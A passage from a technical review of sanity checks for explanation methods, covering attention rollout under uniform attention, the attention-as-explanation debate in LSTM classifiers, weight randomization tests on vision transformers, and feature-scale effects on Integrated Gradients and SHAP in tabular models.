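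This is a failure if someone uses the map to justify a decision, because the same map would also justify the opposite decision. But *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) treats rollout as a direct readout of how the transformer routes information to the [CLS] token. For that purpose, the test randomizes the wrong layers. They don't affect the routing, so the map shouldn't change. In both cases the result follows from the formula, so there is no need to run the experiment.

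A map that ignores the class can still find important parts of the input. When Chefer and colleagues masked image pixels, starting with the highest-scoring, accuracy fell faster with rollout than with Grad-CAM, which depends on the class. Most of their images presumably had one main object, so a map of the important pixels was often enough, even if it ignored the class.

For generative language models, *AtMan* (2023) used a partial workaround that appended the target answer to the prompt and collected attention only from the answer's positions. The map can then differ between answers, but only because the input differs. Rollout still does not use the probabilities that the model assigns to the answers. On a question-answering dataset, this version of rollout reached a mean average precision of 23, compared with 74 for the AtMan method, which changes attention and measures the effect on the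 output.

Gradient-weighted attention can respond to a random head, because ∇A depends on the head. Reversing the sign of a linear head reverses the sign of ∇A, so the positive part keeps exactly the entries it previously removed. However, A stays the same and multiplies every entry, so if most attention goes to [SEP], [SEP] can dominate the map under many different heads. The tester can check for this by also comparing ∇A alone. The input multiplier in Integrated Gradients causes the same problem.

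### Rollout when attention is uniform

Testing raw attention or rollout properly requires randomizing the query and key weights, or the layers below that supply their inputs. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) did this for another attention-based map, randomizing the linear layers of the attention modules from the top down, and reports that this destroyed the map. Rollout results are harder to interpret because random attention produces a very specific map.

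Suppose the random query and key weights are so small that every token attends equally to all n tokens. Each Aₗ is then the matrix U, whose entries are all 1/n. Averaging twice gives the same result as averaging once, so U·U = U. Two blocks give

(½I + ½U)² = ¼I + ½U + ¼U = ¼I + ¾U.

Every further block halves the coefficient of I, and the rest goes to U. After L blocks, rollout is

R = 2⁻ᴸ·I + (1 − 2⁻ᴸ)·U.

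For L = 12, the coefficient of I is 1/4096, or about 0.00024. In a text of 20 tokens, [CLS] gets a score of 0.0502 and every other token gets 0.0500. Without [CLS], the scores are all tied, so a rank correlation is undefined, although rounding errors may still produce a number.

A freshly initialized model comes close to this. If the vectors have 768 entries of typical size 1 and the weights have a standard deviation of 0.02, as in BERT, then by a rough calculation the numbers that enter the softmax have a standard deviation of about 0.31. The attention weights in a row then have a coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) of about 0.3, and averaging 12 attention heads reduces it to about 0.09.

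Such flat maps make cosine similarity almost useless. If a map has the coefficient of variation c, its cosine with a perfectly flat map is

1/√(1 + c²).

For c = 0.3 this is 0.96. A trained model could have a meaningful map with this much variation, and the tester would still report a cosine of 0.96 if randomization removed all of it. The number depends only on how flat the trained map was, so the same complete loss would give 0.45 with c = 2. A high cosine alone therefore doesn't show insensitivity, and the tester should also report how much each map varies.

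Gradient-weighted attention can also become flat when the gradients are small, because each Gₗ is then close to the identity, and so is their product. Averaging the rows of an identity matrix gives a flat map. This may be why gradient rollout in *qZACH-ViT*, a model without a [CLS] token, had a cosine of 1.000 after full randomization but a rank correlation of −0.130.

Attention maps are flat after fresh initialization because the new weights are small. If the query and key weights were 1.8 times as large, the standard deviation of the attention scores before the softmax would rise to about 1, and the attention weights of a single head would have a coefficient of variation of 1.3. Shuffling the trained weights keeps their size, so it can produce a map with sharp peaks on arbitrary tokens. The map's cosine similarity with the trained map could then be much lower than after fresh initialization,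 although both procedures remove what the model learned.

### Why rollout responds weakly to the upper blocks

The same algebra shows what happens in a cascade from the top. Let P be the rollout of the six lower blocks, which are still trained, and let the six upper blocks have uniform attention. The complete rollout is

R = (1/64)·P + (63/64)·UP.

Every row of UP is the average of the rows of P, so the [CLS] map becomes almost exactly the average of all tokens' maps in the trained lower half, rather than becoming flat. If those maps were already similar, the explanation hardly changes. Trained models can come close to this without any randomization. In Abnar and Zuidema's examples, raw attention was almost uniform above the third of six blocks, so by this formula about seven eighths of the final map was an average over tokens.

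A more general bound holds for any attention weights in the upper blocks, because each row of R is always a weighted average of the rows of P. If κ is half the largest total absolute difference between two rows of P, replacing the upper blocks can move at most a share κ of the map's total weight from some tokens to others. When κ is 0.1, at least 90% of the weight stays on the same tokens.

Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, use this quantity, known as the Dobrushin coefficient, to describe rollout as a whole. They show that when it is small, all rows of R are close to one common row, whose entries are the column averages of R. In transformers that they trained to predict people's age from blood and other clinical measurements, the rows became more alike with depth. They note that this similarity is not evidence of learning, because multiplying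 attention matrices tends to produce it with or without training. Only the entries of the common row can distinguish a trained model from a random one, and these entries differed between the two in their runs.

Sixt and colleagues found the same mathematics in modified backpropagation methods, but there it made the maps independent of the later layers of a convolutional network. For rollout, it makes a cascade from the top a weak test. Randomizing the queries and keys of all blocks, or starting the cascade from the bottom, avoids the problem.

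In a language model that generates text, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Uniform attention then favours the start of the text. In each block, half the weight stays where it is and the other half spreads evenly over the current and earlier positions, so the average distance from the first token shrinks to three quarters. For the last of n tokens, the average position in the rollout map is

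1 + (n − 1)·(3/4)ᴸ.

With 100 tokens and 12 blocks, this is about 4. For this reason alone, the maps of a random model and a trained one could both concentrate on the first few words. Abnar and Zuidema warn about this bias and recommend correcting for the number of tokens each position can see.

### Changing the attention and watching the output

Jain and Wallace's experiments test a different property from weight randomization. Suppose the tokens in an attention layer have different keys but identical value vectors, which hold the content that attention mixes. Randomizing the query and key weights would change the attention, so it would pass the sanity check. But no change in attention could affect the output, because every weighted average of identical vectors is the same. Conversely, if a model computed attention by a fixed formula that used no learned weights, the attention would fail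 the check. Randomizing the weights would not change it, even though the output might depend heavily on the attention.

In the main version, a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the text in both directions, produced a vector hₜ for each word t. A single attention layer assigned the weights αₜ, and an output layer used only the weighted average Σαₜhₜ. None of the models were transformers. Seven of the tasks were binary classification, including film reviews, news topics and the detection of diabetes in hospital discharge summaries. The other tasks were question answering and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

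Jain and Wallace first compared attention with two other importance scores, the gradient and the change in output after removing a word. They used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation based on the share of pairs in the same order. On the seven binary tasks, the average correlation with the gradient was between 0.08 and 0.47. When they replaced the LSTM with a simple layer that processed each word separately, it rose to between 0.65 and 0.81. Noise from unimportant words would probably have lowered both sets of values, so it does not explain the gap. But Chaszczewicz recounts a later objection by Neely and colleagues that low agreement counts against attention only if the other score is close to ideal.

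In the permutation test, Jain and Wallace kept the model's parameters and word vectors fixed, shuffled the attention weights of each text 100 times, and recorded the median change in the output. For many texts the change was small even when one word had received a large share of the attention. In one negative review, where much of the attention was on "waste", the median change was 0.006.

The adversarial test searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by at most 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. The difference between the two sets of weights was measured with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which cannot exceed 0.69. For a significant number of texts, the test found alternatives with a high divergence. In the review above, the new weights favoured "was" instead of "waste", and the prediction stayed at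 0.01.

Patients whom the model identified as diabetic were a clear exception in both tests, since changing the attention usually changed the output for them. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words in those records are such strong evidence that the model's output depends on them.

The adversarial test can change the attention weights without changing the prediction much, partly because there are many more weights than constraints. In a binary classifier, the output depends on a single number, z = Σαₜzₜ, where αₜ is the attention weight on word t and zₜ is the value z would take if all the attention were on that word. An average IMDB review has 179 words, so its 179 weights must sum to one and keep z within the allowed range. The tolerance of 0.01 in the prediction also lets z move further for some texts than for others. If the original prediction is 0.5, z must stay within 0.04 of its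 original value. If it is 0.01, any z below −3.9 is acceptable, including values that move the prediction even closer to 0.

The "Where is Sandra?" example is also theirs, and it is less damaging than it looks. In the passage, John travels to the garden before Sandra does, and the adversarial attention is on the word "garden" in John's sentence instead of Sandra's. The answer is almost unchanged, as expected when the word is the same in both places.

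### Attention in models trained to disagree

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that these adversarial attention weights did not come from a model. Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each text, but a real attention layer computes them from learned parameters shared across all texts. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four other tests, using the same LSTM design on six of the binary tasks.

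Wiegreffe and Pinter first trained models whose attention was fixed to be uniform. On two news datasets, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell by less than 0.01. They dropped these datasets because a model that doesn't need attention is a poor test of whether attention explains anything. They then trained eight models from different seeds. Attention varied little between seeds on SST2-style film sentences, but it varied a lot for patients without diabetes. This makes the large differences that Jain and Wallace had found for those patients less surprising.

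For the third test, they trained a multilayer perceptron that processed each word without its context, and combined the results using attention weights from another model.

| Task | LSTM with its own attention | LSTM with uniform attention | Perceptron with uniform weights | Perceptron with the LSTM's attention | Perceptron with an adversary's attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
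| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

All values are F1 scores. The LSTM's attention weights helped the perceptron on every task, and helped it more than weights it had learned itself. These weights therefore contain useful information about words. Some of that information may be about the label, however, because the LSTM processes the whole text before assigning weights. It could emphasize positive words whenever it has already recognized a review as positive.

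The last column comes from the fourth test. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete adversarial models to match the original predictions while moving their attention as far away as possible. The loss for each text was

TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ) − λ·KL(αₐ‖α),

where ŷₐ and αₐ are the adversary's prediction and attention, TVD is the difference in predictions, KL is the difference in attention, and λ sets the balance between them. On all four tasks, they found models with a Jensen–Shannon divergence above 0.4 and no real loss of accuracy.

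Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that adversarial models can make similar predictions with different attention weights, but that these adversaries are less extreme than those of Jain and Wallace and their weights usually make poor guides for a perceptron. The results vary by dataset. On IMDB, one adversary's attention reached a divergence of 0.615, close to the maximum, while its F1 score was 0.905 and its predictions differed by only 0.022 on average. This supports Jain and Wallace. On diabetes, the F1 score fell to 0.690 at a divergence of 0.646, which is worse than with uniform attention, so the model seems to need roughly the attention it learned.

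The perceptron test also cannot show whether an adversary's attention is faithful to the adversary. An LSTM can carry the evidence from "dull" to the position of a comma. Attention on the comma would then be faithful to that model but useless to a perceptron that receives only the comma.

None of the four tests is a weight randomization test, but two come close because they change the weights and examine the attention. The comparison of seeds is the retraining control applied to attention. The trained adversaries are almost the reverse of a random model because they have different weights but the same outputs, so a change in attention counts against attention as an explanation. The uniform attention test resembles giving a transformer small random query and key weights, which makes its attention nearly uniform. However, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the rest of the model around uniform attention,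 whereas a weight randomization test leaves the other layers unchanged.

### How far context spreads the evidence

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) held attention to a lower standard, testing only whether it identifies the important inputs to the attention layer, regardless of how those inputs relate to the original words. They set chosen attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and checked whether the predicted class changed. The models classified reviews and questions into five or ten classes.

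In models that attend to whole sentences, removing the sentence with the highest weight usually had a larger effect on the output than removing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of texts, neither removal changed the predicted class. Serrano and Smith then removed items in descending order of attention weight until the class changed, and repeated this with items ranked by the gradient of the prediction with respect to each attention weight. In every model with a context-mixing encoder, the gradient ranking was the one that needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking was.

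The encoder made a large difference. With a recurrent encoder over the whole text, a large share of the words often had to be removed before the class changed. With an encoder that combined only neighbouring words, the class changed much sooner, and without any encoder, attention did about as well as the gradient or better. This fits the higher correlations that Jain and Wallace found with their word-by-word model. Attention is a better guide when the vector at a word's position still represents mainly that word. Transformers mix context in every block, so there is little reason to expect raw attention in their upper blocks to do better than it did in these recurrent models.

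### Newer language models

Recent experiments on transformers have mostly followed Jain and Wallace in changing the attention. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) tested GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and two LLaMA-3.2 models. They added a constant of up to 2 to the pre-softmax attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in all layers and heads. This raised average attention to them at a distance of five tokens by 16% to 24%. The change had no effect on the predictions of GPT-2 and the smaller LLaMA model. It seemed to harm the larger LLaMA model, and the effects on OPT roughly cancelled out.

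They conclude that average attention describes these models but does not determine their behavior. The evidence is suggestive, but the intervention was mild. Adding 2 multiplies a token's weight by 7.4 before rescaling, so a final rise of at most 24% means little attention moved. They did not check the rise at the longer distances where they report no effect, and they ran the LLaMA models with only two seeds.

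*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) measures attention, without changing it, when a model obeys or breaks an instruction not to use a certain word. In the hardest cases, average attention to the forbidden word was almost the same in failures (0.011) and successes (0.012), and average attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both. Averaging over attention heads could hide a difference in a few of them, and the study calls attention a sign of routing, which need not show what information the model uses.

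A tester could cover both kinds of experiment in one run by shuffling the query and key weights in every block of a fine-tuned text classifier and leaving everything else trained. The tester would then compare the attention maps after subtracting their means, with a retraining control, and record how much the predictions change. If the maps stay similar, they depend on something other than the learned queries and keys, such as position or the word vectors. If the maps change but the predictions do not, the predictions for those texts did not depend on the learned attention, and the maps cannot explain them. If both change, attention passes the test, although the blocks above the shuffled layers then receive inputs unlike any in training, which could change the predictions by itself. Replacing attention with uniform weights and retraining the model, as Wiegreffe and Pinter did, would remove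 that doubt.

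## Vision transformers under weight randomization

Vision transformers (ViTs) and convolutional networks can classify the same photographs, so comparing them changes the architecture but not the type of data. The few published weight randomization tests on ViTs suggest that attributions depend on the weights. In one study, randomizing a whole model mostly destroyed the original ranking of image patches for all six methods tested. The tests don't establish whether attributions are more or less sensitive to randomization on ViTs than on convolutional networks, because the models also differed in pretraining, size and the share of weights randomized. None of the tests included Guided Backpropagation, the method that failed most clearly on convolutional networks.

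### From pixels to patch tokens

The standard ViT-B/16 splits a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. A learned matrix E maps the 768 colour values of each patch to an embedding, and the model adds a positional embedding to it. After the last block, the classification head uses only the class token's vector. Any patch can influence any other from the first block on, whereas the early layers of a convolutional network combine only neighbouring pixels.

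This design removes one source of plausible maps from untrained networks. Let xₚ be the pixel values of patch p and zₚ its embedding. Since zₚ is Exₚ plus a constant, the chain rule gives

∂f/∂xₚ = Eᵀ · ∂f/∂zₚ.

Each row of E is a filter the size of a patch, so the pixel scores inside a patch are a weighted sum of these filters. In an untrained ViT the filters are noise, so the plain gradient inside each patch should look like noise too. In the one-layer convolutional network, outlines appeared because ReLUs switched on or off at borders, but nothing comparable happens within a patch. Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient can still show outlines because they multiply by the pixel values.

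A coarser pattern may remain in how scores differ between patches. Most ViTs apply layer normalization before each attention layer, so doubling a patch's vector changes little downstream and roughly halves the gradient with respect to it. An untrained ViT could therefore give high gradient scores to patches with small embeddings, such as mid-grey areas whose pixel values are close to zero after preprocessing. This prediction still needs to be tested. If it is correct, two random models given the same images should both score these patches highly.

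### Where to read Grad-CAM

On a ViT, each dimension of the token vectors can take the place of a convolutional feature map, with one value per patch. If hₚₖ is dimension k of patch p and n is the number of patches, Grad-CAM computes

wₖ = (1/n) Σₚ ∂f/∂hₚₖ and mapₚ = max(0, Σₖ wₖhₚₖ).

It then arranges the patch scores in a 14 by 14 grid and enlarges the grid to the size of the image.

The choice of layer is critical for Grad-CAM because the class token last receives information from the patches in the attention step of the last block. After that step, changing a patch's vector cannot change the output of a head that takes only the class token as input, so ∂f/∂hₚₖ is exactly zero for every patch. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by computing Grad-CAM at the normalization at the start of the last block.

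*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) used a normalization layer after the last block's attention. With the standard head, averaging the gradient over the patches alone would give a map of zeros. If the average includes the class token, the map isn't zero, but it shows how well each patch's vector matches the direction in which changing the class token would raise the score, rather than the patch's influence on the output.

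The localization results fit this concern. On photographs of cats and dogs, Cedro and Chlebus selected as many top-scoring pixels as the animal occupied and measured the share that fell on the animal. For Grad-CAM, this share was 31% on ViT-B/16 and 46% on a pretrained ResNet-50, compared with about 30% for randomly chosen pixels. In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, the highest-scoring pixel on ViT-B/16 fell inside the object's bounding box in 93% of images, compared with about 60% for a random point. The two studies used different images and measures, so the layer may not explain the whole gap between their results.

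The implementation can also matter. Nishankar and colleagues measured max-sensitivity, the largest relative change in a map when the input changes slightly. For Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16, it averaged 1.94 with one implementation and 0.27 with another. A weight randomization result for "Grad-CAM on a ViT" is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester names the layer and the software.

### Re-initializing ten layers

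Cedro and Chlebus ran the same weight test on convolutional networks and ViTs. They trained or fine-tuned each model on greyscale pet photographs, then re-initialized ten randomly selected layers and compared the maps before and after. They used 32 test images for each of three seeds. Their degradation score is 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between the two maps, so a score of 0 means the map stayed the same or became its exact negative.

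Of the five methods, GradientSHAP resembles Integrated Gradients but averages over random baselines and noisy inputs. Feature permutation replaces a patch with the patch at the same position in other images and measures the effect on the model's output. The DenseNets in the comparison are convolutional networks whose layers pass their outputs directly to many later layers.

| Model | Pretraining | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | GradientSHAP | Grad-CAM | Feature permutation |
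|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | None | 0.788 | 0.688 | 0.773 | 0.619 | 0.762 |
| ResNet-50 | None | 0.848 | 0.713 | 0.801 | 0.593 | 0.857 |
| ResNet-101 | None | 0.890 | 0.803 | 0.888 | 0.575 | 0.934 |
| DenseNet-121 | None | 0.729 | 0.668 | 0.766 | 0.534 | 0.560 |
| DenseNet-201 | None | 0.740 | 0.722 | 0.814 | 0.570 | 0.714 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1k | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.996 | 0.904 | 0.986 |
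| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21k | 0.832 | 0.800 | 0.930 | 0.693 | 0.929 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21k | 0.785 | 0.801 | 0.922 | 0.571 | 0.880 |

How sensitive the ViTs look depends on which convolutional network they are compared with. ViT-B/16 has higher degradation than ResNet-18 for all five methods, but the pretrained ResNet-50 has higher degradation than both ViTs for all five. The study includes no ViT trained from scratch, so it cannot separate the effect of attention from that of pretraining. Even the pretrained models are not a fair match, because their pretraining datasets differ in size. ImageNet-1k has just over a million images, and ImageNet-21k has more than 14 million.

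Cedro and Chlebus conclude that pretraining makes explanations depend more on learned weights, and the two versions of ResNet-50 support this. It is also possible that a network trained from scratch on about 5,000 pictures stays closer to its initial weights, so drawing new initial weights destroys less.

Ten layers are also a very different share of each model. Counting only convolutional and fully connected layers, and excluding shortcut connections, they are more than half of ResNet-18 and a tenth of ResNet-101. ViT-B/16 has 74 layers, made up of six linear layers in each of its 12 blocks, the patch projection and the head. ViT-L/16 has 146. If every layer is equally likely to be drawn, the test randomizes the input layer with a probability of 56% in ResNet-18, 14% in ViT-B/16 and 7% in ViT-L/16. Over three independent draws, the patch projection of ViT-L/16 has about an 81% chance of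 keeping its trained weights every time. Missing the input layer matters because Hedström and colleagues found that randomizing from the input upwards changed attributions faster than from the output down.

Coarse maps also tend to get lower degradation scores. Unrelated maps seldom correlate at exactly zero, and taking absolute values stops positive and negative correlations from cancelling out. For one image with 196 independent patches, the average absolute correlation between unrelated maps is about 0.06, which gives a degradation of about 0.94. On the 7 by 7 grid that a ResNet uses for Grad-CAM, the degradation for unrelated maps is about 0.89, or lower if neighbouring cells have similar scores. Pooling the images before computing the correlation would bring both values closer to 1. Grad-CAM had the lowest degradation in all eight models, but its smooth maps could account for part of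 that. Comparing the same method across models is therefore safer than comparing methods within a model.

### Randomizing a whole ViT

*qZACH-ViT* randomized every parameter, which avoids the problem of unequal shares. The model is tiny, with two blocks and about 250,000 parameters, and was trained on only 50 images per class. It has no class token or positional embeddings and averages over the patches instead. The test used 28 medical images, four from each of seven datasets.

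One of the six methods, RISE, hides random parts of the image many times and averages the masks, weighted by the model's output. In the table, top-10% overlap is the share of the roughly 20 highest-scoring patches that the two maps have in common, which is about 0.10 by chance. The last column, calculated from the study's reported cosine, gives the coefficient of variation that two unrelated, non-negative maps would need to have that cosine.

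| Method | Cosine | Rank correlation | Top-10% overlap | Variation that would give this cosine by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in map | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 | 20% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 | 77% |
| Grad-CAM on tokens | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 | 30% |
| Attention rollout | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 | 40% |
| Gradient attention rollout | 1.000 | −0.130 | 0.141 | 2% or less |
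| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 | 3% |

The measures disagree because the cosine depends mostly on how flat the maps are. To make its built-in map, the model computes a number eᵢ for each patch, the evidence for the class, and applies a softmax:

Aᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ).

If half of the 196 patches have evidence 0.2 above the middle value and half have evidence 0.2 below it, their scores are about 0.0061 and 0.0041. If a random model assigns the same two scores to patches without regard to the original order, the cosine is 0.963, the same as the value in the table. Even completely reversing the order would give 0.925. The study's fourth measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, has the same weakness. It is only about 0.010 for unrelated maps that vary by 20%, close to the reported 0.0102. The results on all of these measures are consistent with the built-in map having lost its original order.

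The top-10% overlap contradicts the claim in *qZACH-ViT* that Integrated Gradients is the most clearly sensitive method under all four measures. The Integrated Gradients maps from before and after randomization shared about 4.4 of their top 20 patches, compared with 2.2 for the built-in map and 2 by chance. Only attention rollout had more overlap. The low cosine similarity of the Integrated Gradients maps suggests mainly that they are uneven. The input multiplier may cause the remaining overlap, since patches far from the baseline can get high scores under any weights.

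Any real similarity between the trained and random models' Integrated Gradients or rollout scores must come from the content of the patches, not from fixed preferences for certain positions. Without positional embeddings, each patch keeps its score when the patches are rearranged, in both models.

The negative rank correlations are hard to interpret because the average may rest on only seven pairs of models, since the four images from each dataset presumably share one trained and one random model. As with random heads on text, correlations of opposite sign could cancel in the average. If each pair had a correlation of 0.5 in size with a random sign, the average over seven pairs would have a standard error of about 0.19, so −0.163 would not be unusual. The near-chance overlap of the built-in map makes strong agreement in several pairs unlikely, but only the absolute correlations for each pair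 could show whether strong correlations cancelled.

Gradient attention rollout has a cosine of 1.000 because the identity matrix dominates its maps and makes them nearly flat. The trained model's map must have been nearly flat too, since with variation of more than about 3%, the cosine could not have rounded to 1.000 even against a perfectly flat map. Yet on the trained model, the method predicted the effect of hiding single patches better than all others except patch occlusion, with a rank correlation of 0.196. Small differences in a map can therefore contain useful information about how the patches rank.

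Randomization destroyed that order, so gradient attention rollout passes the sanity check on the measure that matters to most readers. Software usually fits the colour scale to a heatmap's minimum and maximum, so differences of 2% fill the full range of colours. A rank correlation, or a cosine computed after subtracting each map's mean, therefore better reflects what a reader sees.

### Checks by the inventors of new methods

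*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2025) introduces HiT, a transformer with built-in explanations. The class token collects information from the patches, which do not attend to one another. It also skips the fully connected layers, so its final vector is a sum of contributions from the patches. Applying the classifier to each contribution gives a map whose values add up to the class score. The simpler design reduces accuracy, as the larger HiT reached 75.0% on ImageNet while a standard ViT of the same depth reached 81.1%.

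Jeanneret and colleagues randomized HiT from the output layer down and plotted the absolute rank and Pearson correlations between the resulting maps and the original. Both fell below 0.5 once the classifier was randomized and then stayed roughly level. The researchers regard these values as low and infer that the maps show which parts of the image the model uses.

The inference goes too far, because a pass shows only that the map depends on the weights. A correlation just below 0.5 is also not necessarily low, since unrelated maps would have an average absolute correlation of about 0.06 if their 196 patches varied independently. A random classifier still receives the same trained contributions, and patches with large contributions may stand out whatever the classifier's weights are. Comparing maps from two random classifiers would show how much similarity this causes. Other experiments in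 the study also applied rollout and Grad-CAM to HiT, but the randomization results cover only HiT's own maps.

*Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* randomized the attention modules of DeiT-small, a ViT with 12 blocks, in four cumulative steps of three blocks each. The fully connected layers, normalization, patch projection and classifier kept their trained weights. The paper shows the degraded maps but reports no similarity score.

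The method multiplies the class token's attention to each patch by that patch's value vector. Both come directly from the layers that the test randomized, so the map was almost certain to change. Randomizing only the fully connected layers would have been more informative, because they affect the map less directly. The same paper measured localization on 39,488 images for this model, so suitable data were available for a randomization score, but it doesn't report one.

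Like many papers that introduce a new method, both papers apply the check only to their own method and illustrate the result with a few pictures. They don't test an established method under the same procedure, so a reader cannot tell whether the change is unusual. The pictures also don't show how similar two unrelated maps would look. Plain gradients or simple noise could produce equally convincing images.

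### Do rankings of methods carry over?

In August 2026, Nishankar and colleagues provided indirect evidence, since none of their five metrics involved randomizing the weights. They applied up to 13 attribution methods to ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 and six newer designs, using 1,000 ImageNet images. The newer designs include Swin, which limits attention to small windows, and EfficientViT, which replaces softmax attention with a linear form that requires less computation. Two of the metrics measured faithfulness, and the other three measured localization, stability and the concentration of scores.

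Rankings of the methods by localization had an average Spearman correlation of 0.35 between pairs of models (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.48). Shuffled rankings would average 0. The correlation between ResNet-50 and the larger EfficientViT was only 0.17, mainly because Grad-CAM fell from joint first place to last.

The low average is less informative about the standard ViT. The correlation between ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, calculated from the published localization scores, is about 0.48 for the 11 methods they share. It rises to about 0.73 without Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM that relies on higher derivatives, so this one unstable method causes much of the disagreement. With so few methods, either correlation could change a lot if the benchmark included different ones.

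The localization metric also leaves little room to distinguish good methods on ResNet-50, where eight of the 11 scored at least 0.92. The bounding box covers 59% of the image on average, so a map that always peaks near the centre scores well. When Nishankar and colleagues measured the share of attribution inside the object's exact outline, no method exceeded 0.60 on any model. On that measure, VarGrad, which uses the variance of gradients over noisy inputs, equalled or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight models. The models also range from about 9 to 88 million parameters, so size could explain some of the differences between architectures.

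The stability results may be the most useful for weight randomization. Grad-CAM++ averaged a max-sensitivity of 0.19 on ResNet-50 and 17.2 on ViT-B/16. In a second run on 100 images, the median on ViT-B/16 was only 2.0, but one image reached 523, and 12 images produced constant or undefined maps. A method this unstable would easily pass a weight randomization test because its map changes even when the weights do not, so the tester should first compare maps from the same model under slight input noise. Attention rollout had the opposite problem. Its maps were nearly flat and hardly changed, with a max-sensitivity of 0.09.

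### What a matched comparison would need

A fair test would vary architecture and pretraining independently, by training a convolutional network and a ViT of similar size on the same images, once from random weights and once after identical pretraining. DeiT-small, with about 22 million parameters, is closer in size to ResNet-50 (about 23.5 million) than ViT-B/16 is (85.5 million). Using five seeds for each of the four combinations would require 20 trained models and would also provide the retraining control. The two architectures should reach similar accuracy, because a less accurate model may have less learned structure to lose when its weights are randomized.

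The simplest weight test for comparing a ViT with another architecture would randomize every parameter in both models, including the ViT's class token and positional embeddings. A cascading test, which randomizes layers cumulatively, would show more detail, but randomizing the same number of layers does not change both models equally. It is better to compare them at points where randomization has changed their class scores by the same amount. The tester can measure this change by the correlation between the original and new scores across many images and classes.

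All maps should have the same resolution before they are compared. Averaging the pixel scores within each of the 196 patches would give gradient maps the same resolution on both architectures, while Grad-CAM would need a 7 by 7 grid to match ResNet-50. Rank correlations should be reported both with and without the signs of the scores. Comparing the maps from two random models of each type would give the chance level, which may differ between the architectures because of normalization and positional embeddings.

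The comparison should also include Guided Backpropagation. It doesn't apply directly to most ViTs because it changes the backward pass through ReLUs, and standard ViTs use a smoother function called GELU. The tester could train a ViT with ReLUs in its fully connected layers, as *qZACH-ViT* did on a small scale. Attention would still use an ordinary backward pass, so positive and negative contributions could cancel there. If Guided Backpropagation passed on this ViT but failed on the matched convolutional network, attention or the patches could be the reason. A third model that cuts the image into the same patches but processes them with convolutions would help separate those two explanations.

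## Tabular models, including trees

The columns of a table can have very different scales, such as incomes in dollars and proportions between 0 and 1, while the pixels of an image share one scale. Integrated Gradients and SHAP give larger scores to features that lie further from a baseline or average, so these differences in scale can keep their attributions similar after weight randomization. Many tabular models consist of decision trees, which have no weights to randomize, so a tester has to shuffle the labels and refit the model instead.

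### Feature scale

Take a linear model f(x) = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ and let μᵢ be the average of feature i. Integrated Gradients with the average row as its baseline gives feature i the score

wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ),

because the gradient is wᵢ everywhere on the path. SHAP gives the same score. To see why, let the features in a set S keep their values from the explained row, while the others take values from random rows of the data. The average output, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the marginal value, is b plus wᵢxᵢ for every feature in S and wᵢμᵢ for every other feature. Adding feature i to S changes it by wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), whichever features are already there, so averaging over all orders of joining makes no difference. Another version of SHAP conditions on the known features and gives the same result when the features are independent.

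Suppose three features of one row differ from their averages by 10, 1 and 0.1:

| Feature | Deviation | Trained weight | Trained score | Random weight | Random score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | −0.8 | −8 |
| x₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| x₃ | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.07 |

The features have the same order by score magnitude under both models, and the absolute scores have a cosine similarity of 0.999. Normally distributed random weights would reproduce the full ranking about 87% of the time, so this agreement is typical. But the plain gradients, which are the weights, rank the features quite differently in the two models.

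The scores are correct for both models. For this row, the random model's output also depends mainly on x₁, because x₁ has a large numerical scale. The similarity between the scores therefore doesn't show that Integrated Gradients or SHAP ignores the weights.

Before training a network on a table, people usually standardize each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If the standard deviations here are 10, 1 and 0.1, all three deviations become 1. The equivalent trained model has weights of 5, 1 and 0.2, so its scores stay the same. The random model's scores become −0.8, 1.3 and 0.7, which puts x₂ first, but every order is equally likely across random draws. For the plain gradient, standardizing instead changes the trained model's ranking, putting x₁ first rather than x₃, and leaves the random model's gradients unchanged.

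Standardizing the features does not remove the input multiplier (the embedding, in text) from the scores within a row. If a person's income is four standard deviations above average, income will get a large absolute score under most weights. If the standardized features and the weights are normally distributed, the absolute scores that two unrelated linear models give to the features in one row of a wide table correlate at about 0.39.

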